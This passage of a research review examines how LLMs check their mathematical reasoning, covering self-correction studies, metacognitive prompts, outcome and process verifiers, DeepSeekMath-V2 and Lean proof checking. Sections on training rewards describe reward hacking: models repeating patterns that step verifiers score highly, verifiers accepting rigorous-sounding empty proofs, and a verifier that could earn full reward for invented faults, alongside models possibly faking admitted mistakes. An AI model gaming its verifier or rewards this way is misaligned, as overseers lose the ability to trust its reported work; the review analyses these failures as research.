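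They then fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. With solutions written by Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates per example instead of one raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points, despite covering only half as many questions. More accurate first answers contributed 3.75 points of this gain and later checking contributed 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution. With solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, 1.15 of it from later checking. First answers account for most of the gain in both cases, but the share due to later checking depends on whose solutions the model learns from.

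Kang and colleagues suspect that the repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, but they didn't test this. They did test whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. For about 6,000 problems, they had one solution that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one, and they varied the share of corrections in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no trend. The chance that a model would follow a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

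Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than it increased the gain from later reflections. Kang and colleagues compared two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after this training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points respectively, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### How good does the checker have to be?

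*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies self-checking in networks small enough for controlled experiments, with 1 to 16 million parameters. The networks multiply whole numbers or solve Sudoku puzzles and use no natural language. After each step, the network labels that step right or wrong. If it labels the step wrong, it returns to the previous state and tries again.

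Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the network rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If it keeps trying until it accepts a step, the accepted step is right with probability

q = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

In a simplified problem of n steps, where one accepted error ruins the solution, accuracy is μⁿ without checking and qⁿ with it. Yu and colleagues prove that, given unlimited computation, checking raises accuracy exactly when

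e₋ + e₊ < 1

Random guessing makes the checker's two error rates sum to exactly 1, so any checker better than chance is good enough. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, the network solves 35% of problems without checking. A checker that misses half of all errors and rejects a tenth of correct steps raises this to 55%.

Unlike the condition for a requested review to improve accuracy, this one doesn't depend on how accurate the model already is, because after wrongly rejecting a step the model just tries again. But more wrong rejections mean more attempts. In the example, the network needs about 12 proposals to complete a correct ten-step solution. If it wrongly rejected 45% of right steps, it would need about 18, and accuracy would be only 38%.

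In the experiments, checking improved accuracy for the 4- and 16-million-parameter networks but did not reliably help the smallest ones. Learning to label steps also made the 1- and 4-million-parameter networks better at multiplication when they did no checking at test time. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that training on checks improves first answers.

Reinforcement learning did not make the networks better checkers overall. On multiplication, they rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts during training, since each false rejection wastes one. Accuracy improved on problems of the sizes used in training but hardly changed on longer multiplications. It is unclear whether large language models make the same trade-off, since their checks are far more varied than a right-or-wrong label.

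### Corrections before the first candidate answer

Studies that look for corrections only after the first candidate answer miss any made before it. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12, and writes "the hypotenuse is 16. Wait, √169 is 13, so the perimeter is 30." The check corrected an error, but 30 is the first candidate answer, so Kang and colleagues' method would count the solution as correct on the first try. Their finding that training mainly improves first answers is therefore compatible with training also improving self-correction before those answers.

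This gap is largest on hard problems. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 2,522 tokens before its first candidate answer on MATH-500 and 12,254 on AIME 2025, which leaves a lot of room for corrections before that answer.

Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that checking works better during the first solution than afterwards. They inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that there was an error in its early reasoning. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, it refused to correct the error in 31.1% of cases and changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in 64.2%, leaving about 5% for real corrections. Because the prompts pointed out the error, the 67.1% overstates what the model would catch unaided. Still, the contrast suggests that a reasoning model's checking is weakest after its first candidate answer.

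## What do metacognitive prompts add on mathematics problems?

Reasoning models check their work because of their training. Metacognitive prompting aims for similar behaviour in ordinary models by telling them when to plan, when to check and how to judge the result. Some of these methods raise accuracy on competition mathematics by more than ten points over a plain chain of thought. But much of that gain comes from other sources, such as better worked examples, help from a stronger model or much more computation, and the main experiments don't isolate any contribution from self-monitoring.

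### Five stages, tested on language

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, put five instructions into a single prompt. The model has to:

1. clarify its understanding of the text;
2. make a preliminary judgement;
3. critically assess that judgement, and reconsider it if unsure;
4. give a final decision and the reasons for it;
5. state its confidence from 0 to 100% and explain the figure.

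In one example, the task is to decide whether "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" are paraphrases. The model first writes that one question is plural and the other singular, then that this hardly matters, and answers yes with 95% confidence.

Wang and Zhao tested metacognitive prompting on ten language-understanding datasets, including ones on paraphrases, word meanings, clinical notes and contracts. Across four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, average scores with these prompts were 4.8% to 6.4% higher in relative terms than with "Let's think step by step". They reported the best result from several runs, which makes small differences hard to trust. They left arithmetic to future work, so their results are not evidence about mathematics.

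The error analysis matches what happened when models reviewed their own mathematics. One question was whether "excite" means the same thing in "Excite the neurons" and in a sentence about fireworks that excited a crowd. At stage 2 the model correctly said no. At stage 3 it reasoned that both sentences involve triggering a reaction and switched to the wrong answer with 90% confidence.

### Worked examples chosen by skill

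In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) applied a different idea to mathematics. They asked GPT-4 to name the skill each problem requires, then used these names to choose worked examples for new problems.

GPT-4 first gave each training problem one skill label, which produced about 500 labels for GSM8K and 5,000 for the harder MATH. Most were too specific to reuse, such as "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation" for a question about the circle inscribed in a triangle. GPT-4 then grouped similar labels, which left 22 skills for GSM8K and 117 for MATH. It relabelled the problems with these skills, and the circle question came under "understanding of triangles". For each test problem, the model picks the most relevant skill from the list, and the prompt includes randomly chosen solved problems with that label.

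On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 93.0% with the usual fixed examples, 92.9% with random ones and 94.3% with skill-matched ones. The gain over fixed examples is about 17 questions, few enough that chance could explain some of it. MATH left more room for improvement:

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-4 on MATH |
|---|---|
| Standard fixed examples | 42.2% |
| Complex examples | 50.3% |
| Examples from the same broad topic, such as algebra | 50.3% |
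| Examples with the same skill label | 53.9% |

Didolkar and colleagues emphasise that choosing examples by skill label gains 11.6 points over the standard examples. Choosing examples by topic gives about 8 of those points, and this requires no metacognition from the model because the topic names come with the dataset. The skill labels add the other 3.6. With 5,000 test problems, that difference is unlikely to be chance, so the finer labels seem to help.

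In another version of the method, GPT-4 wrote a program to compute the answer. Skill-matched examples raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 52.0% to 59.3%, but this comparison lacks a topic-matched control. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 82.0% with examples chosen by skill label and 76.8% with examples retrieved by similarity to the question. A similarity control on MATH would be more informative, because the labels made the most difference there.

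GPT-4's skill labels also helped Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model from another company, whose accuracy on MATH was 26.1% with topic-matched examples and 28.4% with skill-matched ones. Didolkar and colleagues argue that the labels show GPT-4 has knowledge of its own thinking, since using them improves its answers. But the labels can hardly describe Mixtral's thinking, so the simpler explanation is that they describe the problems, which takes useful knowledge of mathematics but not self-monitoring. Taking a majority vote over four solutions helped Mixtral more than the labels did, adding 4.0 points with skill-matched examples and 4.6 with topic-matched ones.

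### Prompts that ask for self-correction

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested prompting models explicitly to monitor their reasoning. They wanted to know whether a prompt alone could get a model to write out what they call Meta Chain-of-Thought, the exploration and dead ends that come before a solution and that textbooks usually leave out.

Xiang and colleagues compared five prompts on MATH. The baseline gave minimal instructions, and a second prompt added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The "Think" prompt asked for an inner monologue in which the model could reflect, revise and backtrack, and another version added three worked examples of such a monologue. "Think & Verify" required a second check of any solution the model was confident in and allowed roughly six attempts. To measure self-correction, they counted phrases such as "I made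 a mistake", "oops" and "let me reconsider".

With the baseline and step-by-step prompts, fewer than 0.5% of each model's solutions contained an admission of error. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose to 12.65% with "Think" and 25.67% with "Think & Verify". For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was only about 1% to 4% with those two prompts.

Models did not reliably do better at mathematics when they admitted more errors. On the easiest problems, "Think & Verify" gave the same accuracy as simpler prompts while often using more than twice as many tokens. On harder problems, the extra tokens did not consistently improve accuracy either, even though this comparison favours the elaborate prompts by letting them use more computation.

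Solutions in which a model corrected itself were also more likely to end in a wrong answer. Models probably both doubt themselves more and fail more often on hard problems, so this correlation doesn't prove that self-correction does harm. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the models were copying the style of careful reasoning, and perhaps faking mistakes because the prompt seemed to call for them. Researchers could test this by checking whether the steps the models corrected were actually wrong.

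Small models may be especially unlikely to benefit from metacognitive prompts. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Advani on reasoning models, which suggests that these prompts can harm models below about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The small models corrected some errors but introduced new ones as they reflected.

### Plan, monitor, vote

*MDToC* (Ta, Oates and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several language model calls. In the planning stage, a model proposes two or three mathematical concepts that might solve the problem and expands each into one or two more specific ideas.

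In the monitoring stage, a generator writes small calculation steps for each idea. An evaluator, instructed to use code, checks each calculation and sends wrong ones back with a reason. A fixer then recalculates the steps and corrects any remaining errors, and a solver finishes the solution. The reviewing stage is a majority vote over the finished solutions.

Ta and colleagues compared this with Tree-of-Thoughts, in which a model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the most promising. In their main experiments, GPT-4o did the planning and reviewing and GPT-4o-mini did the fixing, whichever model they were testing. They also ran a version with the tested model in every role. The results on MATH were:

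| Tested model | Prompt with five examples | Tree-of-Thoughts | MDToC with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as helpers | MDToC with one model in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.3% | 53.2% | 60.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.1% | 78.5% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 79.5% | 80.4% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 89.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo does better with the procedure than with a five-example prompt only when it has the helpers. Ta and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that GPT-4o's planning and reviewing use less than 1% of the tokens. But a good plan can be short, so a small share of the tokens doesn't mean the help is small, and they acknowledge that weaker models benefit from GPT-4o's concepts. The stronger models do about as well without helpers, so their gains must come from something else in the procedure.

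MDToC's advantage plausibly comes from checking the arithmetic. With GPT-4-Turbo, it beats Tree-of-Thoughts by 5.7 points on algebra but only 2.2 on geometry, where mistakes are less often calculation errors. Game of 24, a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, provides similar evidence. Ta and colleagues allowed only one concept there, which leaves little to plan, and GPT-4-Turbo still solved 85% of puzzles with MDToC, against 74% with Tree-of-Thoughts. MDToC also used five times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from trying more combinations.

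With GPT-4-Turbo, MDToC uses about 403,000 tokens per MATH problem and costs nearly $20. Tree-of-Thoughts uses 346,000 tokens and costs $13, so it is a reasonable control for token count but a weaker one for voting. If a plain solution takes 1,000 tokens, the tokens used for one MDToC answer would be enough for about 400 plain solutions, and Ta and colleagues do not report a majority vote with that many tokens. They also do not remove the stages one at a time, so the accuracy figures combine the effects of planning, checking and voting.

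A 2026 method by Hou and colleagues gives the model advice drawn from failed practice questions instead of asking it to monitor its current solution. Such advice also helped Self-Refine. On MGSM, adding brief warnings to a step-by-step prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 52.9% to 54.4%, adding hints about how to reason raised it to 54.1%, and adding both raised it to 54.6%. A hybrid version reached 56.4% by using, for each category of question, the kind of advice that had worked best on a separate validation set.

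The different kinds of advice gave similar results, which suggests that the exact form of the advice matters little. The advice draws on an answer key, so a useful control would give the model the same practice questions and answers as ordinary worked examples. The hybrid test is also small. It holds out only a tenth of MGSM, which is built from 250 problems, though each is repeated in several languages.

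### Stated confidence and internal signals

Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers often use "metacognition" for any reflection and revision, which only loosely matches its meaning in psychology. Psychologists use the term for monitoring (judging how well one's thinking is going) and control (changing course in response). A prompt can easily make a model write "I am 90% confident", but such statements show that the model has information about its own correctness only if its confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

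Wang and Zhao's figures allow a rough test of whether models' stated confidence tracks accuracy, though only on language tasks. They counted confidence above 75% as high. Models stated high confidence in 88.1% of their predictions, and 63% of those were right, compared with 43% of the rest, so stated confidence was somewhat informative. But 60.7% of all predictions were right, so knowing that a model was highly confident raised the expected accuracy by only about two percentage points. Models were also highly confident in 83% of their wrong answers. Wang and Zhao interpret the results as a sign of self-awareness, which seems to overstate them.

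Signals inside the network may be more informative. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, used a model's internal states to calculate a confidence score for each step of its mathematical solutions. They tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the more advanced MinervaMATH. Two of their six measures follow how activations change from layer to layer, and the other four use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

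One of these is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose a model has just written "c = √169 =". If it gives 13 a probability of 98% and 14 the other 2%, the entropy is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). If it divides the probability 50%, 30% and 20% among three numbers, the entropy is about 1.03. The model might write 13 in both cases, so a reader of the text could not see the difference.

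Ma and colleagues used a process reward model to judge which steps were right. On GSM8K, its scores had a significant positive correlation with the confidence scores calculated from Qwen2.5-7B's internal states, and entropy was the most promising measure. The correlation dropped sharply on the harder datasets, where a warning of likely errors would be most useful. Since the labels came from another model, some of the agreement could also arise because the same kinds of step are difficult for both models.

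Ma and colleagues also adjust each step's score to take account of what follows. If s is the original score of step i and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the adjusted value is

Q(i) = s(i) + γ Q(i + 1)

They calculate this backwards from the last step, then rescale the values to sum to 1, so an early step gets credit or blame for the steps after it. They report that this makes the internal signals better at predicting which steps are right, and it requires no training. They also cite work in which a probe on a model's internal states predicts whether its final answer is right.

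Models may lose some information when they put their confidence into words. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives figures for the M-ratio, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could do so given the model's ability at the task. A value of 1 means that the confidence uses all the available information. One study calculated confidence from token probabilities and found values of roughly 0.85 to 1.05, while another asked models to state their confidence and found 0.62 to 0.92. But the two studies used different models and questions, and neither was about mathematics. The second study also found that over 75% of the confidence figures fell on just three values of the 0–100 scale, which alone would lose a lot of detail.

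A model may have information about its own errors and not act on it. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which internal signals predicted success or failure, but the models didn't change their strategy. Tsui's blind-spot experiment points to a similar gap, since models corrected errors in a user's message but missed the same errors in their own replies. An outside program could still use the internal signals, for example to decide when a model should call a tool.

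These prompting experiments on mathematics measured accuracy, cost and how often models admitted mistakes, but none measured faithfulness. The survey describes a system prompt that brought models' stated uncertainty closer to their internal uncertainty by telling them that they have good metacognition. This made their statements about confidence more faithful, but it doesn't show that the steps of a solution match the computation behind it. A model can write a plan, a check or a justification for each step because the prompt asks for one, and still get its answer some other way.

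## How do verifiers raise accuracy, and what do they check?

A verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts, as long as it scores that attempt highest, whereas a majority vote can only return the model's most common answer. In two comparisons that held the model and the number of attempts fixed, verifiers beat a majority vote by 8 and 12 points. A verifier usually receives only the problem and the written solution, so a high score is evidence that the solution is valid but gives little information about the computation that produced it.

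Systems use verifiers to choose among complete solutions or possible next steps, or to write criticism that guides a revision. Developers also use verifier scores as rewards in training.

### Choosing among several solutions

Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. If it tries four times, the chance that every try fails is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. A perfect verifier would pick a correct solution whenever there was one, so accuracy would rise from 0.40 to 0.87.

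Now suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The system returns a random accepted solution, or any of the four if the verifier accepts none. Each try is right and accepted with probability 0.36, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.12, so three quarters of accepted solutions are right. The verifier accepts at least one of the four with probability 1 − 0.52⁴, or about 0.93. Accuracy is then

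0.93 × 0.75 + 0.07 × 0.08 ≈ 0.70

where 0.08 is the chance that a rejected solution is right after all.

False acceptances lower accuracy more than false rejections do. Halving the false acceptance rate to 10% would raise accuracy to 0.77, while accepting every right solution would raise it only to 0.73. With more tries, accuracy approaches 1 if the verifier is perfect, but with this one it levels off at 0.75.

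The imperfect verifier's maximum accuracy is much lower on hard problems, because wrong solutions outnumber right ones. If only 1% of tries succeed, a perfect verifier with 100 tries reaches 63% accuracy, while the imperfect one reaches about 4% because nearly everything it accepts is wrong.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied this method to GSM8K, the benchmark they released with the paper. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For a new problem, the system samples 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest estimate.

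With this verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that gave only one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to a thirtyfold increase in model size. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that its system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

Two results from Cobbe and colleagues suggest that their verifier wasn't checking the mathematics very thoroughly. First, a large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. Second, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem, then fell. Sampling more solutions makes it more likely that a wrong one will get a very high score. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions reduces this problem, and with 3,200 samples it worked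 best to include about the top 30.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Labelling solutions by their final answers also trains the verifier to rate some solutions with wrong steps as correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how common such solutions are on GSM8K using *trace error*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

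In one of their problems, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day has two days in it, but it still multiplied by 2 and gave the right answer, 12.

A model trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer had a trace error of 19.8%. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions had a trace error of 11.4%, although the two gave almost the same number of wrong final answers. These trace errors are rough because Uesato and colleagues had annotators rate 200 solutions per model, and the annotators often disagreed. The first model's trace error is 7.9% if only errors that both annotators saw are counted, and 31.7% if errors that either saw are counted.

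Uesato and colleagues used verifiers to choose among 96 samples from a model trained by imitation. A verifier trained on human labels for each step cut the model's trace error from 11.4% to 3.5%. More surprisingly, an outcome verifier, trained only on final answers, cut it to 4.4%. The outcome verifier's step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a verifier than working out the answer itself. They warn that these results may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

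Outcome verifiers can therefore learn to check steps, but they don't guarantee that the solutions they select have correct steps. When an outcome verifier selected among solutions from the model trained only on final answers, the trace error was still 12.4%.

### Scoring every step

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy between outcome verifiers and process reward models. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a large difference in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used the harder MATH benchmark and far more human labels. Annotators marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

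Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with four steps at 0.98 each scores 0.92. The patched solution to the triangle problem gives the hypotenuse as 16 but then adds 13. A verifier might assign 0.10 to the line with the wrong hypotenuse. With the other steps still at 0.98, the score would fall to 0.09, even though the final answer of 30 is correct.

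Lightman and colleagues kept the solution-writing model, a version of GPT-4, fixed. The process reward model chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

They also tested the verifiers on science and mathematics exams too recent for GPT-4 to have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The outcome verifier did worse than the vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams. Its small overall lead came from the AMC competition problems, on which voting reached only 32.8%.

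The two verifiers in these tests had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model labelled identical sets of solutions for new verifiers. Step labels again worked best. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than checking final answers, they think because checking only the answer accepts solutions that reach it by wrong steps. They think the earlier tie arose because Uesato and colleagues had too few step labels for the advantage to show.

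Having people label each reasoning step is expensive, so later methods avoid it. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations from a step and counts how many reach the right answer. This count estimates how likely the step is to lead to the right answer, so a wrong step can score well if the model corrects the error later. LeanPRM instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary prose.

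Process reward models also don't always transfer well to new problems. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that general language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

A system can also use step scores while it writes a solution. It generates several candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there, so it doesn't waste computation on a solution that has already gone wrong. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, however, this raised the final-answer error by 1 to 2 points compared with scoring complete solutions.

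### Rewards for looking right

Verifiers are easier to exploit when they supply the reward in training, because the model can adapt to their weaknesses. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common case in which every good step earns a reward, so a model can collect more by repeating patterns that the verifier scores highly, without getting closer to a solution. To prevent this, He, Mu and colleagues merge consecutive correct steps into one unit and reward the unit once. With step rewards of this kind, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.67 points on AIME 2024, or two of its 30 problems.

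A small change to a solution's wording can also change its score substantially, as Pan and colleagues note in their survey of reward modelling. A verifier learns from a limited set of texts, and training moves the language model towards texts that are less and less like them. The survey traces several known biases, including a bias towards length, to the gap between the proxy that training rewards and the quality of the reasoning.

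*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step verifiers bring back the problem that RLVR had solved, because a neural network is easier to fool than a checker that compares final answers. The paper is promoting its own rule-based alternative, but this point is sound. The trade-off is that a final-answer checker is reliable partly because it ignores the steps.

### A verifier that checks its own criticisms

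Comparing final answers doesn't work for a proof, because the whole text is the answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write, criticise and revise proofs in ordinary language.

They began with the verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earned

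1 − |s′ − s|

as long as it kept to the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward in full even if it invents the errors it reports. Suppose a proof fails at its seventh line and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gives 0, but for a nonexistent error in the third line, earns full reward, though its criticism would mislead anyone trying to repair the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because these ratings were also part of the training reward, some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than from better criticism.

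The next stage was to train the proof-writing model. Before this training, it tended to claim that its own proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. This resembles Tsui's finding that models overlook errors in their own replies. Shao and colleagues had the model write a proof and then assess it, and rewarded both parts:

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

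The quality term is high only when the model correctly predicts the verifier's score and the meta-verifier confirms the model's reasons. A perfect proof with a sound self-assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as fatally flawed and describes the flaw correctly, and 0 if the model gives it full marks.

For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. The system keeps the 64 best proofs, pairs each with 8 analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and has the model write a revision for every pair. It repeats this up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 of its analyses. The model can write more than 8,000 proofs for a single problem this way.

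Experts then graded the top-scoring proofs. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These grades are much better evidence than the paper's comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school competition problems, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs. Only DeepSeek's model had been trained to get high scores from that verifier.

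Passing 64 checks is a demanding standard. If the checks were independent, a correct proof would need about a 99% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing them all. But the same model performs every check, so repetition only helps catch errors that the model recognises at least some of the time.

### Verifiers in research mathematics

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, described in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), uses a similar loop for research problems. Running on the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think, it generates a solution, verifies it, corrects it and repeats until the result appears reliable. It can also search the web to confirm that a cited theorem exists and use outside tools to check complicated expressions. According to the lectures, Aletheia has produced mathematical papers written entirely by AI.

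Checking research proofs is harder than grading competition answers because the proofs rely on outside theorems and unwritten conventions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested four verification systems on 21 proofs. The standard systems repeatedly accepted text that was written in a rigorous style but had no real mathematical content, because they had no way to check the theorems it cited.

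The paper's own, stricter system had the opposite problem: it withheld approval from 3 of the 11 valid proofs, all three by Aletheia. One of these inverts the diagonal entries of a matrix, although the stated conditions allow those entries to be zero. The human expert had accepted the proof because such matrices have positive diagonals in practice, so whether a proof counts as valid can depend on what the reader assumes.

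Using several verifiers gives some protection against one verifier's mistakes. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that worked on an open problem for 186 hours and would announce a solution only if three verifiers, each a different language model, approved it. One verifier approved three claimed solutions that another, a GPT model, rejected. If the system had used only the verifier that approved them, it would have announced all three.

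Requiring unanimity also meant that one faulty model could block every proof. In 10 of 12 rounds of verification, one of the models returned an error or an unreadable reply, which the system counted as a rejection. No proof could have passed in those rounds, however good, and the system gave no warning. A long run of rejections can therefore look like rigorous checking when part of the system is broken.

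*ReasFlow* (2026) pairs a proof-writing agent with a verifier for applied mathematics, but acknowledges that its finished proofs may still contain errors and need human evaluation.

### How much does the verifier add?

Newer systems tend to combine verification with a better model and much more computation. Few papers make the fairest comparison, which keeps the model and the number of samples the same and changes only how the system chooses among the samples.

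| System | Test | Same model without the verifier | With the verifier | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | 77.7% (vote over 96 samples) | 85.9% | None |
| Lightman and colleagues | Recent exams | 61.3% (vote over 100 samples) | 72.9% | None |
| *TinyGSM* (2023) | GSM8K | 68.2% | 81.5% | Several solutions to choose from |
| *AI co-mathematician* (2026) | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48% | Parallel attempts and tools |
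| Shao and colleagues | IMO 2025 | Not reported | 83.3% | Cannot be separated |

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a single answer was right 58.9% of the time. Voting among several solutions from the same model added 18.8 points, and weighting each vote by the verifier's estimate of the probability that the solution is right added another 8.2. Most of the gain therefore came from sampling more solutions. TinyGSM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, gained 13.3 points from its verifier, up from 68.2%. Some of that gain probably also came from having more than one solution, since the 68.2% was measured without any selection.

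The AI co-mathematician, a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 23 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time. The problems are very hard and have checkable final answers, and the research organisation Epoch AI ran the test without letting the developers see them. The developers credit the combination of parallel lines of investigation, compulsory review cycles and tools. The system did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, but it isn't possible to tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the reviews.

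DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results are even harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues don't report how the starting model would have done in the same contests, or how the finished model would do if it generated thousands of proofs and chose among them in a simpler way. They do show that proofs improve over successive revisions, but again according to their own verifier. The expert grades show that the whole system works, but not how much of its success is due to verification.

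### Proofs that a program can check

Lean avoids the weaknesses of learned verifiers. It is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules, so confident phrasing has no effect on the result.

Language models can now write long formal proofs. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a formal proof, about 10,000 lines long, of a result in the mathematics of plasmas. Gemini Deep Think wrote the original proof in ordinary mathematical language, Anthropic's Claude Code translated it into Lean, and Lean's kernel checked the result. A mathematician supervised the work.

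People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. If someone mistakenly wrote that the triangle's hypotenuse was both 13 and 16, the assumptions would contradict each other, and Lean would accept a proof that the perimeter is 30, 33 or any other number.

Lean checks proofs reliably, so a system can safely build on each partial result it confirms. *VERITAS* (2026) tested this with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Its search phase, which extends work that Lean has confirmed, produced 37 proofs with one model (17% of the theorems it proved) and 53 with the other (26%). The first round of search found most of these proofs, and later rounds added 8 and 13 respectively.

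VERITAS also separates the effect of a verifier's verdicts from that of its explanations. When the researchers hid Lean's error messages and the rejected attempts from the model that writes the proof steps, the system proved only four or five fewer theorems, so most of the search's benefit remained without the explanations. Lean's messages may be a special case, though, because they show where a formal proof fails but not how to repair the idea behind it.

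Verifiers that check proofs in ordinary prose are still useful because some areas of mathematics are hard to formalise. Shao and colleagues' system solved 5 of the 6 problems at IMO 2025 without translating them into Lean. They note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved the same number.

### What does a passing score establish?

A Lean proof that compiles is certainly valid, provided it states the intended theorem. A high score from a learned verifier makes a solution more likely to be valid, by an amount that depends on how often the verifier accepts invalid solutions and how hard the problem is. Neither result shows that the model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote.

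The derived and recalled triangle solutions are the same text, so even a verifier with better mathematics couldn't distinguish them. Scoring individual steps doesn't help either. Pan and colleagues define the reward for a step as a function of the problem and the text up to that step. Like a reward for the whole solution, this leaves out the model's internal activations.

Extra checks of the text have the same limit. DeepSeek's meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the criticism, which are all text. Shao and colleagues call their verifier "faithful", meaning that the faults it reports are really in the proof. Being accurate about a document in this way is a different property from being faithful to a computation.

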